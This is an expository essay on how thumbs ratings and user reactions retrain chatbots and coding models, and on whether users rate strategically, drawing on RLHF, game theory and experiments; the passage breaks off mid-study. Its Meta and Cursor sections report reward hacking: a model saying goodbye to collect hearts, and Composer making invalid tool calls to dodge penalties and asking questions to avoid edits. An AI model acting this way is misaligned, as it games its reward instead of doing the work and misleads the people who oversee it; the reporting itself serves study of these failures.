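# Performative feedback loops when users know their ratings retrain the model

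## How thumbs ratings become training data

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that writes text piece by piece from probabilities it computes using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first set the weights by training the model on a very large body of text, then adjust them so that people find the answers useful and pleasant. Users supply some of the data for this second stage. ChatGPT and Anthropic's chatbot Claude show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath their answers, and pressing either can add the conversation to the training data for a later model. Coding assistants often don't have these buttons, and their makers instead record whether the programmer kept the code.

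In the rating loop, a company deploys a model, users rate its answers, and the company uses the ratings to train the next model. A user who presses thumbs-down because the answer was bad gives a sincere rating. Someone who knows about the loop can also give a strategic rating, which is meant to influence the next model, whatever she thought of the answer. How much a strategic rating can achieve depends on how the company processes ratings and trains on them. These methods differ between companies, and most companies describe them only in outline.

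### From a click to changed weights

Suppose a user asks for a summary of her lease, the answer leaves out the notice period, and she presses thumbs-down. In a typical system, the app logs her rating with the conversation up to that point. Engineers then filter the log. They may remove personal details and abusive entries, and they decide the proportion of liked and disliked answers in the training set. They use this data to train a reward model, a separate model that takes a conversation and an answer and outputs a single number estimating how well people will like the answer. They then use those numbers to train the chatbot. Engineers test the new version, often including an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the new version while others keep the old one. If the results are good enough, the company deploys the new version and users start rating its answers.

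When a user gives a lease summary a thumbs-down because of the notice period, the rating doesn't record that reason. The same rating could have meant that the summary was too long or too cheerful, and only a pattern across many ratings can separate these explanations. The rating also affects much more than answers about the lease, because the reward model trained on it will score answers to other people's questions that no user ever rated.

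Engineers worked out most of this procedure with paid annotators in place of users, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning is training by trial and score: a model produces something, a score comes back, and an algorithm shifts the weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. In RLHF the annotator usually reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. To turn such choices into scores, engineers assume the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests. If the reward model gives answer A the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), the predicted chance that an annotator prefers A is

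P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If two answers have equal scores, the reward model gives each a one-half chance of being chosen, and if answer A leads by one point, its chance rises to about 73%. Engineers fit the model by minimising a loss, which measures how badly it predicts. The loss for each comparison is −log P(chosen answer over rejected answer). When A leads by one point, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chooses A and 1.31 if she chooses B. Each training step raises the score of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with larger changes when the model gave the choice a lower probability. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so the effect of a hard question or a dull topic cancels out because it is the same for both answers.

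A thumbs rating applies to a single answer, so it needs a different loss from a comparison between two answers. The reward model converts its score r into the probability of a positive reaction, p = 1 / (1 + exp(−r)). The loss is −log p if the user liked the answer and −log(1 − p) if she did not. This is called the logistic loss, or binary cross-entropy. Its slope gives a push on the score equal to the observed label (1 or 0) minus p, so a thumbs-down on an answer with a predicted 90% chance of approval pushes the score down nine times as hard as one on an answer with a predicted 10% chance. A user's mood can cancel out in a comparison because it affects both answers, but it remains in a single rating. A user annoyed by her landlord may give a good summary a thumbs-down, and the loss treats that rating like any other.

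Once the reward model exists, the chatbot writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the chatbot's weights. Without a constraint, this process tends to find odd text that scores well for no good reason. Engineers therefore usually maximise the average reward minus a penalty, β × KL. KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the chatbot's probabilities have moved from their starting values, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. The penalty limits how much any set of ratings, sincere or strategic, can change the model in one round.

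### Meta's Love reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained versions of a chat model on reactions from users of its assistant, Meta AI. Users could hold a finger on an answer and choose a heart, the Love reaction. The team compared hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down with retention, defined as whether a new user was still active 8 to 14 days after the first day. A rise of ten percentage points in a user's share of hearts went with 8% higher odds of retention. The same rise went with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. These are correlations, with some controls for how heavily people used the assistant on their first day, and they do not establish that earning more hearts makes people stay. The team chose the heart as its training signal and left thumbs-down out of this reward model.

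About 0.1% of the assistant's messages receive a heart. The team built a training set of a million examples and raised the share of hearts in it to 10%, labelling every other message 0, so a message that drew no reaction counted as a negative example. Relative to such a message, one heart weighs about 111 times as much in this training set as in the raw traffic. Engineers rebalance data this way because a model could otherwise predict "no heart" every time and be right 99.9% of the time, but it means that a small number of people supply the positive examples.

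The team named the reward model P[Love] and trained it with the logistic loss. To train the chatbot, they combined P[Love] with a reward model for helpfulness, which they had fitted to annotators' comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss, and another for safety. Helpfulness always had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while P[Love] had a weight of 0 in a baseline version, 0.1 in a moderate one and 0.3 in an aggressive one. The chatbot generated four candidate answers to a prompt and was trained on the one that the reward model ranked highest, with a KL penalty to keep the chatbot near its starting point.

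In the live test, each version answered at least a million prompts. The moderate version drew 9.7% more Love reactions than the baseline, and the aggressive version drew 28% more. The larger gain is small in absolute terms, from about 100 Love reactions per 100,000 messages to 128. The smaller gain is barely significant by the usual statistical standard (p = 0.034). Han and colleagues calculated that figure as if every prompt were an independent trial, but they had assigned the versions by user, and each user may send many prompts. A few users who often give Love reactions could therefore make the true uncertainty wider. The 28% gain is much harder to attribute to chance. The helpfulness score fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one.

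The aggressive version also said goodbye more often. The word "bye" appeared in 0.72% of the baseline's responses, 2.0% of the moderate version's and 2.8% of the aggressive version's. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one exchange, a user typed gibberish several times, and the assistant wished him well and said goodbye each time. Engineers call this reward hacking, which means that a model learns to score highly without doing what the score was meant to measure. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have received one, and the model learned to say goodbye even when there had been no pleasant conversation.

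The hearts were presumably sincere rather than strategic, but the reward model still learned the wrong lesson from them. It also discriminated poorly between factual and non-factual answers, and it scored some proper refusals low because users seldom give a heart to a refusal. The team tried filtering out examples that taught the model to score refusals low, but this helped only marginally, and in the end they did no major filtering. They left adversarial examples in the training data and relied on the separate safety reward to counter them.

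### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor, a code editor with built-in language models, runs a much faster loop, and its users need not press a rating button at all. The company first applied the method to Tab, a feature that suggests the programmer's next edit. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified example: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that she rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which simplifies to p − 0.25. A model trained to maximise this reward should therefore speak up only when acceptance is at least 25% likely. (The real reward also takes account of the size of a suggestion, among other things.)

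Cursor trains its Tab model directly on users' reactions, without a reward model. The algorithm, a policy gradient method, makes each suggestion more or less probable in proportion to the reward it received. This method requires suggestions from the current version of the model, so each update makes the earlier data out of date. Cursor therefore deployed a new version and collected new reactions every 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Jain contrasts this pace with that of most other providers, which release a new model every few months.

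In March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, described the same approach for Composer, the company's model for longer coding tasks. Each cycle starts with billions of tokens (the fragments in which a model reads and writes text) from users' sessions with the current version. Software in the editor turns what users did into reward signals, and the training system uses them to compute new weights. The engineers then run the new version against tests, including the company's own CursorBench, and deploy it if they see no significant regression. The cycle takes about five hours, so the company can release several versions in a day.

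The team does not list every signal behind the reward, but its A/B test of Composer 1.5 suggests what kind it uses. Composer's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error, so the figures are best read as a company's report of modest progress. Signals of this sort take more effort to fake than a thumbs-down because, for example, a programmer who deletes good code to influence the training has to write it again.

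Composer's training produced two reward hacks. The model has to issue tool calls in a fixed format to read files or run commands, and the engineers had been discarding any example with an invalid call. Composer could therefore escape the penalty for failing a task it was likely to fail by making an invalid call, and training made such calls more common. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples. In the second hack, Composer avoided risky edits by asking clarifying questions, which carried no penalty because part of the reward depended on the code it changed. It asked more questions and made fewer edits until the engineers noticed the falling edit rate in their monitoring and changed the reward.

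Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater danger in live training than in simulation but also harder to get away with, because real users with work to do will object. The argument has some merit, but it holds only if users' objections affect the reward. While the engineers were discarding the broken tool calls, users' annoyance at those calls could not lower the reward. The objections must also be sincere, because users' reactions are both the training signal and the check on it.

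### What companies tell users

For the large chatbots, the public evidence consists mostly of help pages and privacy notices. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* explains that data sharing is on by default for personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts, and that users can switch it off. If users who have opted out press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Business accounts are excluded from training by default.

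Anthropic's terms have much the same effect. Under Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, a thumbs rating on a consumer plan lets the company store the whole conversation for up to five years and train models on it, after removing the link to the user's ID. The page leaves open whether this applies after a user opts out of training, but under the terms of service, as quoted by the tracking service ConductAtlas, Anthropic will still train on material the user has given feedback on. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, found a similar exception in the privacy policy as revised that August. Under the February version, Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2025), the company trained on chats only if users reported them or opted in, or if the chats were flagged for a safety review. Anthropic leaves commercial plans out of training by default,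 but its *Is my data used for training?* reserves the right to use chats that a customer reports through the thumbs buttons.

Google collects more data with each piece of feedback. If a user of its Gemini chatbot turns off the Keep activity setting, Google does not use her future chats to improve its models unless she submits feedback. If she does, Google collects the feedback and the last 24 hours of her chats, including uploaded files and material from connected apps, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* as of October 2026. Trained reviewers read what she sent, and Google may keep it for up to three years, disconnected from her account. The notice covers "feedback" in general and does not single out the thumbs buttons.

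A user who reads these pages can learn that her rating may be used in training, and that OpenAI and Anthropic may use it even after she has opted out, but not how much it will count. Permission to use ratings could cover anything from training a reward model on them to collecting them and never looking at them. None of the three companies states there what share of ratings it uses, how much weight they carry relative to annotators' judgments, or whether it limits the influence of a single very active account. In a rare confirmation, OpenAI said that thumbs ratings had fed a reward used in training the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025. Removing user IDs to protect privacy may also make it harder to limit one person's influence. If Anthropic removes the ID and keeps no other identifier, its engineers cannot tell at the training stage whether fifty thumbs-downs came from fifty people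 or from one.

### Volunteers as a sample

Unlike paid annotators, who judge whatever their employer gives them, users choose when to rate and almost never do. The few who do rate differ from the rest in ways that affect the result. Han and colleagues found that Love reactions cluster in emotional conversations with the assistant, in recommendations and in personal writing. After training on those reactions, the number of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship.

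The chance that an answer gets a heart is the chance that the reader likes it multiplied by the chance that a reader who likes it reacts, so heart counts can misrepresent which answers readers like. Suppose 60% of readers like a plain, correct answer about tax, and one in a thousand of those reacts. Suppose also that 40% of readers like a warm farewell, and one in a hundred of those reacts. The farewell gets more than six times as many hearts per reader, although a smaller share of readers liked it. A reward model trained to predict hearts will correctly predict more for the farewell and rank it higher.

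For this reason, accurate predictions of reactions are weak evidence about users in general. Across ten versions of Meta's chat model, the average P[Love] score on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the rate of Love reactions in live tests. This strong correlation shows that the reward model can predict the behavior of people who leave hearts. The other 99.9% of messages drew no heart, and the training data doesn't distinguish satisfied users who didn't react from dissatisfied ones. OpenAI and Anthropic exclude business accounts by default, which probably skews the sample further, away from office work. Users who want to change the next model also have a reason to rate that indifferent users lack, so strategic raters could make up a larger share of raters than of users.

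### Two fields that study such loops

Researchers studied this kind of feedback in other settings before chatbots made it a common experience. Performative prediction is the study of learning when a deployed model changes the data its developers later train on. Nobody has to intend this change. When a traffic app predicts a jam on one road, drivers take another, so today's forecast affects tomorrow's traffic records. Similarly, if one batch of ratings helps train an assistant to say goodbye, conversations get shorter, and the next batch of ratings comes from those shorter conversations.

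Strategic classification is the study of machine learning when people change their own data in response to a decision rule. If a bank's formula penalises people who hold many credit cards, an applicant who finds this out will cancel a few before she applies, which makes her look like a safer borrower without making her one. She accepts the formula and tries to get a better result from it, whereas a strategic rater tries to change the formula itself. Her rating can't improve the answer she has already received, so any benefit to her comes only with the next model, which will also answer everyone else.

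## Why a user might rate strategically

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, who proposed a general model of strategic classification, give the example of a school that admits children partly by the number of books in the home, because that number correlates with success at school. Books are cheap, so parents who learn of the rule can fill an attic with unread books to get their children admitted. A chatbot user's reasons for misreporting, if she has any, must be different from those parents' reasons.

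### Buying books to pass a test

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe a game between two players called Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule f that gives every applicant +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Contestant has true features x and can replace them with other features y at a cost c(x, y). He picks the y that maximises

f(y) − c(x, y).

Being accepted rather than rejected raises an applicant's payoff by 2, so he changes his features only if making the change subtracts less than 2. Jury's payoff is the share of applicants who get the result they deserved based on their original features.

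Suppose a book costs 0.05 units and the school accepts families with at least 100 books. A family with 70 books buys 30 more for 1.5 units and gets in. A family with 50 would have to pay 2.5 units and decides it isn't worth it. If the school raises the bar to 140, only families that started with more than 100 books will pay to reach it. The school then accepts almost exactly the families it wanted, though many of them had to buy books they didn't need. For costs of roughly this kind, Hardt and colleagues found an efficient algorithm that learns a nearly optimal rule from examples. For arbitrary costs, they proved that even coming close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly on large problems.

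In the game, a user who presses thumbs-down does not change f(y), so she gains nothing now for the effort of clicking. She has a strategic motive only if she looks ahead to a later model and cares what it will be like.

The order of play can also differ from the school example, where Jury moves first and Contestant reacts. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that the order depends on how often each side adapts to the other. Cursor retrains its coding model every few hours, which is probably faster than most programmers change their habits, so users who settle on a way of reacting may move first.

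### Five users and one warmth setting

Suppose a company sets the warmth of its model to the mean of its users' reports on a scale from 0 to 10. Five users want 2, 2, 2, 9 and 9, and each wants the model to be as close as possible to her own number. If they all report sincerely, the warmth is 24/5 = 4.8. One of the users who wants 9 finds this too cold and reports 10 instead. The warmth rises to 5.0, which she likes better.

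The other users can do the same sum. A user's best report is

5 × (her ideal) − (the sum of the other four reports),

cut off at 0 or 10 if it falls outside the scale. While the others are sincere, this gives 45 − 15 = 30 for a user who wants 9, so she reports 10. For a user who wants 2 it gives 10 − 22 = −12, so she reports 0. When everyone is strategic, the reports are 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10, and the warmth is 4.0.

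These reports form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no user can do better by changing only her own. The users who want 2 still find the model too warm, but they already report 0, and a higher number would make it warmer. Likewise, the users who want 9 find it too cold but already report 10. This is the only equilibrium. At any warmth between 2 and 9, the three users who want 2 have reason to report 0 and the two who want 9 have reason to report 10, which brings the mean back to 4.0. The warmth can't settle at 2 or below while two users report 10, or at 9 or above while three report 0.

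Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, proved that a game of this kind always has exactly one equilibrium result and found a formula for it. The result is the median of a list containing the five users' ideals and the four means that would result if one, two, three or four users reported 10 and the rest 0. Here the ideals are 2, 2, 2, 9 and 9, the means are 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the median of all nine numbers is 4.

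When everyone exaggerated, the users who wanted a cool model gained because they had more room to exaggerate. Each of the three could lower her report by 2 points, while each of the other two could raise hers by only 1. The minority still did better than it would under a majority vote, which would set the warmth at 2. Renault and Trannoy were interested in averaging as a way to protect minorities.

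However, the company can no longer tell how strongly users disagree. It would receive the same five reports if three users wanted 3.9 and two wanted 4.1, even though they would then almost agree. It learns only how many users want more warmth than 4.0 and how many want less. A user gives an intermediate report only if the result is exactly her ideal, and even that report may be misleading. If one of the users who want 2 wanted 4.6 instead, she would report 3 and get exactly 4.6.

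Having more users doesn't remove the distortion. *Assessing the extent of strategic manipulation*, a paper on the same voting rule, derives bounds on how far the average vote can differ from the average taste in a large population. If the average ideal on the warmth scale is 5, strategic voting can produce a result as low as 2.9 or as high as 7.1. The result is 2.9 if about 71% of users want slightly less than 2.9 and the other 29% want 10.

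Companies don't set warmth by averaging numbers, but the usual training on comparisons has a similar weakness. According to *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), earlier work showed that standard RLHF implicitly combines preferences by the Borda count, a voting rule in which an option scores a point for every rival that a voter ranks below it. An annotator who prefers A to B and B to C, and who fears that B will win, can mark C as better than B, which takes a point from B without changing A's score.

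### From a scale to a button

A user with a thumbs button can change her threshold for pressing thumbs-up, though she can't report 10 instead of 9. Suppose each of the five users sincerely approves of any answer within 3 points of her ideal warmth. An answer with warmth 5 then gets a thumbs-up from the three users who want 2 and a thumbs-down from the two who want 9.

Now suppose the current model has an average warmth of 4.8, and users believe that a thumbs-up pulls the next model toward the answer they rated. The answer is slightly warmer than average, so strategic users who want a warmth of 2 give it a thumbs-down, although they found it acceptable, and those who want 9 give it a thumbs-up, although they found it too cold. All five users give the opposite of their sincere rating. Strategic users give a thumbs-up when the answer is better than what they expect from the next model, rather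 than when it is good enough.

A user who wants a warmer model can also rate selectively. She might press thumbs-up on warm answers she likes and not rate cool answers she likes just as much. Each rating is honest, but together they are not a fair sample of her opinions.

The effect of not rating an answer depends on how the company builds its training set. If engineers train only on rated answers, an unrated one is left out of training. In the training set that Han and colleagues built at Meta, an answer without a heart counts as a negative example, even if the user loved it, but it carries very little weight compared with a heart. A user who understood this and wanted a warmer model would do better to give hearts to warm answers she only half liked than to withhold them from cool ones.

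Few users could work this out, and a rating may not push the model in the intended direction. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of how Meta improves its conversational models in production, reports that models trained to predict thumbs-up relied too much on the user's mood earlier in the conversation. The ratio of positive to negative ratings also differed between kinds of use, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so these models could score well by recognising the kind of conversation without judging the answer. A thumbs-down meant for a cold reply might therefore mostly lower the score of that kind of conversation. Meta judged the predictors unsuitable for direct training by reinforcement learning and uses them only as additional scores for ranking candidate answers, which gives any single rating less influence.

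### One rating among millions

A user who knew exactly how the company used her rating might still reasonably object that one rating among millions makes no difference. Suppose a million people report how warm they want the model to be, and one of them would give an hour of her time for a full point more. Exaggerating by one point moves the mean by a millionth of a point, which is worth 3.6 milliseconds of her time, less than it takes to press a button. Political scientists have long argued similarly that the chance of deciding a large election seems too small to justify a walk to the polling station.

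The argument explains well why most people never rate. It applies less well to those who do, because once a user has decided to rate, thumbs-down takes no more effort than thumbs-up. A tiny expected benefit could then change her choice unless she dislikes misreporting or enjoys saying what she thinks. Most people probably have some such preference, and with a million raters, even a weak one would outweigh the expected benefit of 3.6 milliseconds.

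One user's ratings have much more influence when a service learns about each user separately. On a video site that fits recommendations to her own clicks, she is the only rater, and skipping a video she likes can noticeably change what she sees next week. The objection that a single rater has too little effect to bother rating strategically therefore fails for personalised services. This doesn't carry over to large chatbots, because their ratings usually train a model that many people share.

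Some topics in a shared model have few raters. With a hundred raters instead of a million, the exaggeration in the example is worth 36 seconds, easily enough to justify a click. Such small groups must be common, since *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) describes the feedback people give AI systems as "often infrequent and low quality". At the rate of hearts in Meta's data, a thousand answers about a rare disease would get about one heart, and the person who gave it would have supplied every positive example on the topic. Still, a reward model uses the same weights for all topics, so ratings of other medical answers also affect its scores for this one. A patient who asks about her disease twice a year also has little to gain.

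Paid annotators are a stronger case than users because there are far fewer of them and each gives many judgments. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, consider a system that keeps collecting feedback and adjusts how much weight it gives each annotator. They argue that annotators in this setting have more room to misreport to gain long-term influence. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* assumes that annotators care about how the final model behaves, not just about the scores that the reward model learns. This assumption seems right for ordinary users too, since they never see those scores.

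A user may also care about other people. *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (Gelman, 2024) discusses Ord's argument that the chance of casting the deciding vote can't be much lower than one in the number of voters, unless the election's result is a foregone conclusion. The total benefit of a better result grows with the number of people it affects, so the expected total benefit of a vote doesn't shrink as the electorate grows. The ratio of people affected to people taking part can be even higher for ratings, because far more people use a model than rate it. If a billion people use the model in the example and each gains the same 3.6 milliseconds, the total is 1,000 hours.

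That total assumes that everyone wants a warmer model. In the five-user example, most people want a cooler one, so a public-spirited user who pushed for warmth would be doing harm, in their view. A user therefore has a moral motive to rate strategically only if she believes the other ratings are misleading. For instance, she might think flattery is bad for people who enjoy it, and press thumbs-down on a flattering answer she enjoyed herself.

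Other people rate because they want someone to hear them. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), which draws on studies at eBay, found that feedback tools often did not make clear how users would benefit. A message such as "your feedback will help improve the model" describes a benefit to the company. Yet participants liked a brief thank-you message, and several took it as a sign that the company would take their feedback seriously. A wish to be heard can give someone a reason to rate without giving her a reason to rate strategically. An annoyed user who presses thumbs-down to vent is usually reporting what she thought of the answer.

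A group of raters can move the mean further than one rater can, but joining a group doesn't increase the effect of a member's own rating. If 10,000 of the million raters exaggerate by one point, they move the mean by a hundredth of a point, but each member contributes only a millionth of a point and could leave the exaggerating to the others. Groups overcome this problem when members feel loyal to one another, enjoy taking part or expect others to notice if they don't.

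The objection holds for an isolated, self-interested user of a large shared chatbot who asks about common subjects. It is weak for annotators and users of personalised services, and it does not address why people with a cause would rate strategically. Experiments are needed to find out how many users fall into each group.

### A theory of naive and strategic users

*User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) analyses the personalised case, in which one user faces one platform that learns only about her. At each step the platform shows her something, such as a film, and she responds, for instance by clicking. The platform has a finite list of user types, and after each response it uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that she belongs to each type. Its algorithm uses those probabilities to choose the next recommendation. The platform commits to the algorithm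 first, and the user then chooses how to behave, knowing exactly how the algorithm works.

A naive user takes whichever action gives her the most from the film in front of her, so she behaves the same way under every algorithm. A strategic user works out what the platform will eventually infer about her from each way of behaving, and chooses the one that leads to the best recommendations in the long run. Cen and colleagues subtract a penalty from her payoff for every departure from naive behaviour, to represent the effort it takes. Their strategic user cares about where the process ends up, not how soon, so the platform can't remove her motive by waiting longer to use her data.

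Their main example is a film service that sorts users into three types: people who click only on horror, people who click only on comedy, and people who click on anything. Consider a user who likes 80% of the horror films and 10% of the comedies. If she is naive, her first click on a comedy rules out the horror-only type. The service classifies her as someone who clicks on anything and shows her equal numbers of both genres, and she clicks on 45% of what she sees. If she is strategic, she ignores the comedies, even the ones she would enjoy. The service then classifies her as a horror fan and makes 99% of its recommendations horror films, and she clicks on about 79%.

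The service earns a fixed amount per click, so her strategy benefits them both. Cen and colleagues prove more generally that, under a fixed algorithm, a platform does at least as well with a strategic user as with a naive one if the user and platform have identical payoffs. The same holds for some partly shared payoffs, including those in the film example. The strategic user in effect corrects for a mistake in the platform's list of types.

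Strategic clicks can mislead the platform when it changes its algorithm. Suppose it decides to show fewer toxic films, including many of the horror films this user likes. It infers from her past clicks that she never watches comedies, so it predicts fewer clicks. But she might start clicking on the comedies she had been ignoring, and for some users the number of clicks would rise. Cen and colleagues prove that such a forecast can be wrong by almost the largest possible margin, even when the new algorithm is very close to the old one and the platform can represent almost any pattern of behaviour. Adding more user types can also backfire. A new type may resemble the user's pretended behaviour but lead to recommendations she dislikes, so she has to distort her clicks even more to avoid it.

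These proofs show that such cases exist, but not how often they occur. But if users are naive, the algorithm treats similar users similarly, and there are enough user types, data collected under one algorithm can predict the results of another to any desired accuracy.

Changing how training uses ratings is the rating-loop equivalent of changing the algorithm. Han and colleagues did this when they gave Love reactions more weight. If users had been choosing their hearts with the old weight in mind, those hearts would have poorly predicted their behavior under the new one. Han and colleagues found a close match between predicted and actual hearts, as one would expect from mostly naive users, although the tests were not designed to detect strategy.

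A platform that suspects users of rating strategically may look for a signal they don't know about. Cen and colleagues imagine that Facebook finds people choose their likes carefully, so it measures how long they pause on each post instead. In their example, once users learn of this, they start to control their scrolling and trust the company less. The same could happen with coding assistants that record whether a programmer kept the code.

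Cen and colleagues would rather remove the motive to rate strategically. They call a platform κ-trustworthy if users gain nothing by behaving strategically and a naive user receives a long-run payoff of at least κ. Without the second condition, a platform that recommended only videos everyone hates would count as trustworthy, because no user could gain by misleading it.

They trace distrust to three causes. The platform's list of user types may not include the user's own. She may have needs that the platform can't detect, as when a shopper who usually buys everyday clothes wants something for a wedding. Or the algorithm may respond too strongly, so that one click on a subject fills her feed with it.

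One remedy is to offer several algorithms and let users choose. In the warmth example, if each user could set the warmth of her own assistant, three would choose 2, two would choose 9, and none would gain by exaggerating. This doesn't help with decisions a company makes once for everyone, such as which dangerous requests the model refuses.

The other remedy is a better way to give feedback. It must take little effort, and the company must use the feedback well. A thumbs button takes little effort, but the company has to guess the reason for each rating. If users could rate facts and tone separately, someone who found an answer correct but cold could report both sincerely. She would still have a reason to exaggerate about tone if the company averaged her rating with everyone else's.

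## What experiments show about people who know they are training a system

### Turning down money to train a machine

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but in experiments people often reject offers of less than about 30% of the total.

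Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, used this game to test whether people behave differently when they know an AI will learn from them. They ran five experiments with roughly 200 to 300 people each, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a news item from their university, Washington University in St. Louis. Participants responded to splits proposed by other people or by an AI. Those told that their choices would train an AI proposer held out for fairer splits than the others did, whether or not they stood to gain from the training. The researchers then invited people to play again and told them that no AI would learn from their choices this time. Those who had trained the AI in the first session still held out for fairer splits.

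The same team ran an earlier study, *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023). In its first experiment, 213 people each accepted or rejected 24 offers of $1 to $6 from a $10 pot. The researchers told 110 of them that their choices would train an AI they would face in a follow-up session, and told the other 103, the control group, nothing about training. The training group rejected more of the offers the researchers had defined as unfair ($1 to $3) and about as many of the fair ones. The published test statistics imply a gap of about 0.36 standard deviations, which means that a random member of the training group would reject more unfair offers than a random member of the control group roughly 60% of the time.

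These participants could have been rejecting unfair offers to get better ones for themselves later, especially as the follow-up session paid a higher bonus. The second experiment therefore added a group of 107 people who were told that they would never meet the AI they trained, but that other participants would. This group rejected more unfair offers than the 101 people in the control group, by about 0.69 standard deviations. The difference was 0.62 for the 127 people who expected to meet the AI themselves, and the two training groups did not differ detectably. Both also rejected more $4 offers than the control group, though the researchers had classed $4 as fair. Participants treated human and AI proposers alike, so hostility to machines doesn't explain the result.

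Participants gave up little money by rejecting unfair offers. Each received 5% of her earnings from one round, chosen at random at the end, so rejecting a $3 offer could cost her at most 15 cents. If each amount came up equally often, someone who rejected every unfair offer gave up about 5 cents on average. Treiman and colleagues suggest that people might put their own earnings first if more money were at stake, as they do in ordinary ultimatum games.

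### What the participants were trying to do

The participants clearly changed their behaviour when they knew they were training an AI, but it's less clear that they did so to influence the AI, as strategic raters would.

A further version of the experiment, described in an article by TRIADS, the university institute that funded the research, gives one reason for doubt. Participants rejected unfair offers at a similar rate even when the researchers told them that nobody in the study would meet the AI they trained. If they had been giving up money to get better offers for themselves or others, the effect should have shrunk. The effect also persisted into a second session, when there was no AI left to influence, which raises the same doubt. Treiman and colleagues interpret this persistence as a habit.

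Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, tested the motive more directly in three experiments. The AI was learning to respond to proposals, and the researchers told some participants that it would respond to their own proposals in a later session. To earn the most, these participants should have accepted stingy offers, both to get the money now and to teach the AI to accept stingy offers from them later. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway, which the researchers take as a sign that people rely more on intuition than on deliberation when they train an AI. The result counts against the idea that participants were maximising their earnings, but it doesn't rule out deliberation, because a person who had thought carefully and wanted machines to refuse unfair deals would also have rejected the offers.

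In the WashU article, Kool made a similar point about the five experiments. He said the team hadn't asked participants about their motives, and that participants may not have been thinking about future consequences. Being told about the training may simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

In every round of the 2023 experiment, the training groups saw a picture of a webcam and a caption saying that the offer would train an AI, while the control group saw neither. People may behave more correctly when they feel watched, so the picture alone could have caused the difference between the groups. A control group shown the same picture with a caption about routine record-keeping would have separated the effect of feeling watched from the effect of knowing about the training.

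If people who know about training mostly follow a norm, their chatbot ratings would not change as the theory of strategic voting predicts. A user in the warmth example exaggerates as far as the scale allows, whereas a user who follows a norm might rate according to what she thinks a good assistant should do. Her rating would still not be sincere, but it could be better for other users than a sincere one. The persistence also suggests that if a company announced it no longer trains on ratings, the same users might not go back to rating sincerely.

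### Who reads the notice

People in the 2023 training groups could hardly miss the caption, but chatbot companies explain most of their training on help pages and in privacy notices. Treiman, Ho and Kool studied a situation closer to this in *Opting In?* (2026), again using the ultimatum game. In the first of two experiments, they varied whether participants could opt into AI training and whether they could read about how their data would train an AI for future participants. Most people opted in, and most didn't read the information. Those who opted in without reading behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read the information rejected more unfair offers. In the second experiment, a detailed explanation held people's attention for about as long as a brief one and changed their behaviour about as much.

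However, the readers chose to read the information and may already have cared more about fairness, so the first experiment alone can't show that the information caused their rejections. The 2023 experiments assigned people to groups at random, which makes it more plausible that information about training has an effect once people take it in.

If chatbot users are similar, most of them rate as though they had never heard that ratings retrain the model, and a minority who know about it rate differently. The mix would change whenever more users learned about the training from a news story or a more prominent notice. A company's ratings could then shift even if people's opinions of the answers stayed the same.

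### Likes on a music player

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested the theory of naive and strategic users using a music player they built. A user isn't naive if changing only her beliefs about the algorithm changes her reactions to songs. The team recruited 750 people online and analysed 657 after excluding those who had technical trouble, failed attention checks or behaved in extreme ways. Each person listened to music in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart the songs. The player chose songs at random, regardless of these reactions, so the groups did not differ in the kind of music they heard.

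The researchers told half the participants that the player would learn their taste and recommend music to them at the end. They told the other half that the study was about what music people in general like. Before the second session, they told one randomly chosen group that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song. A third group got no such information.

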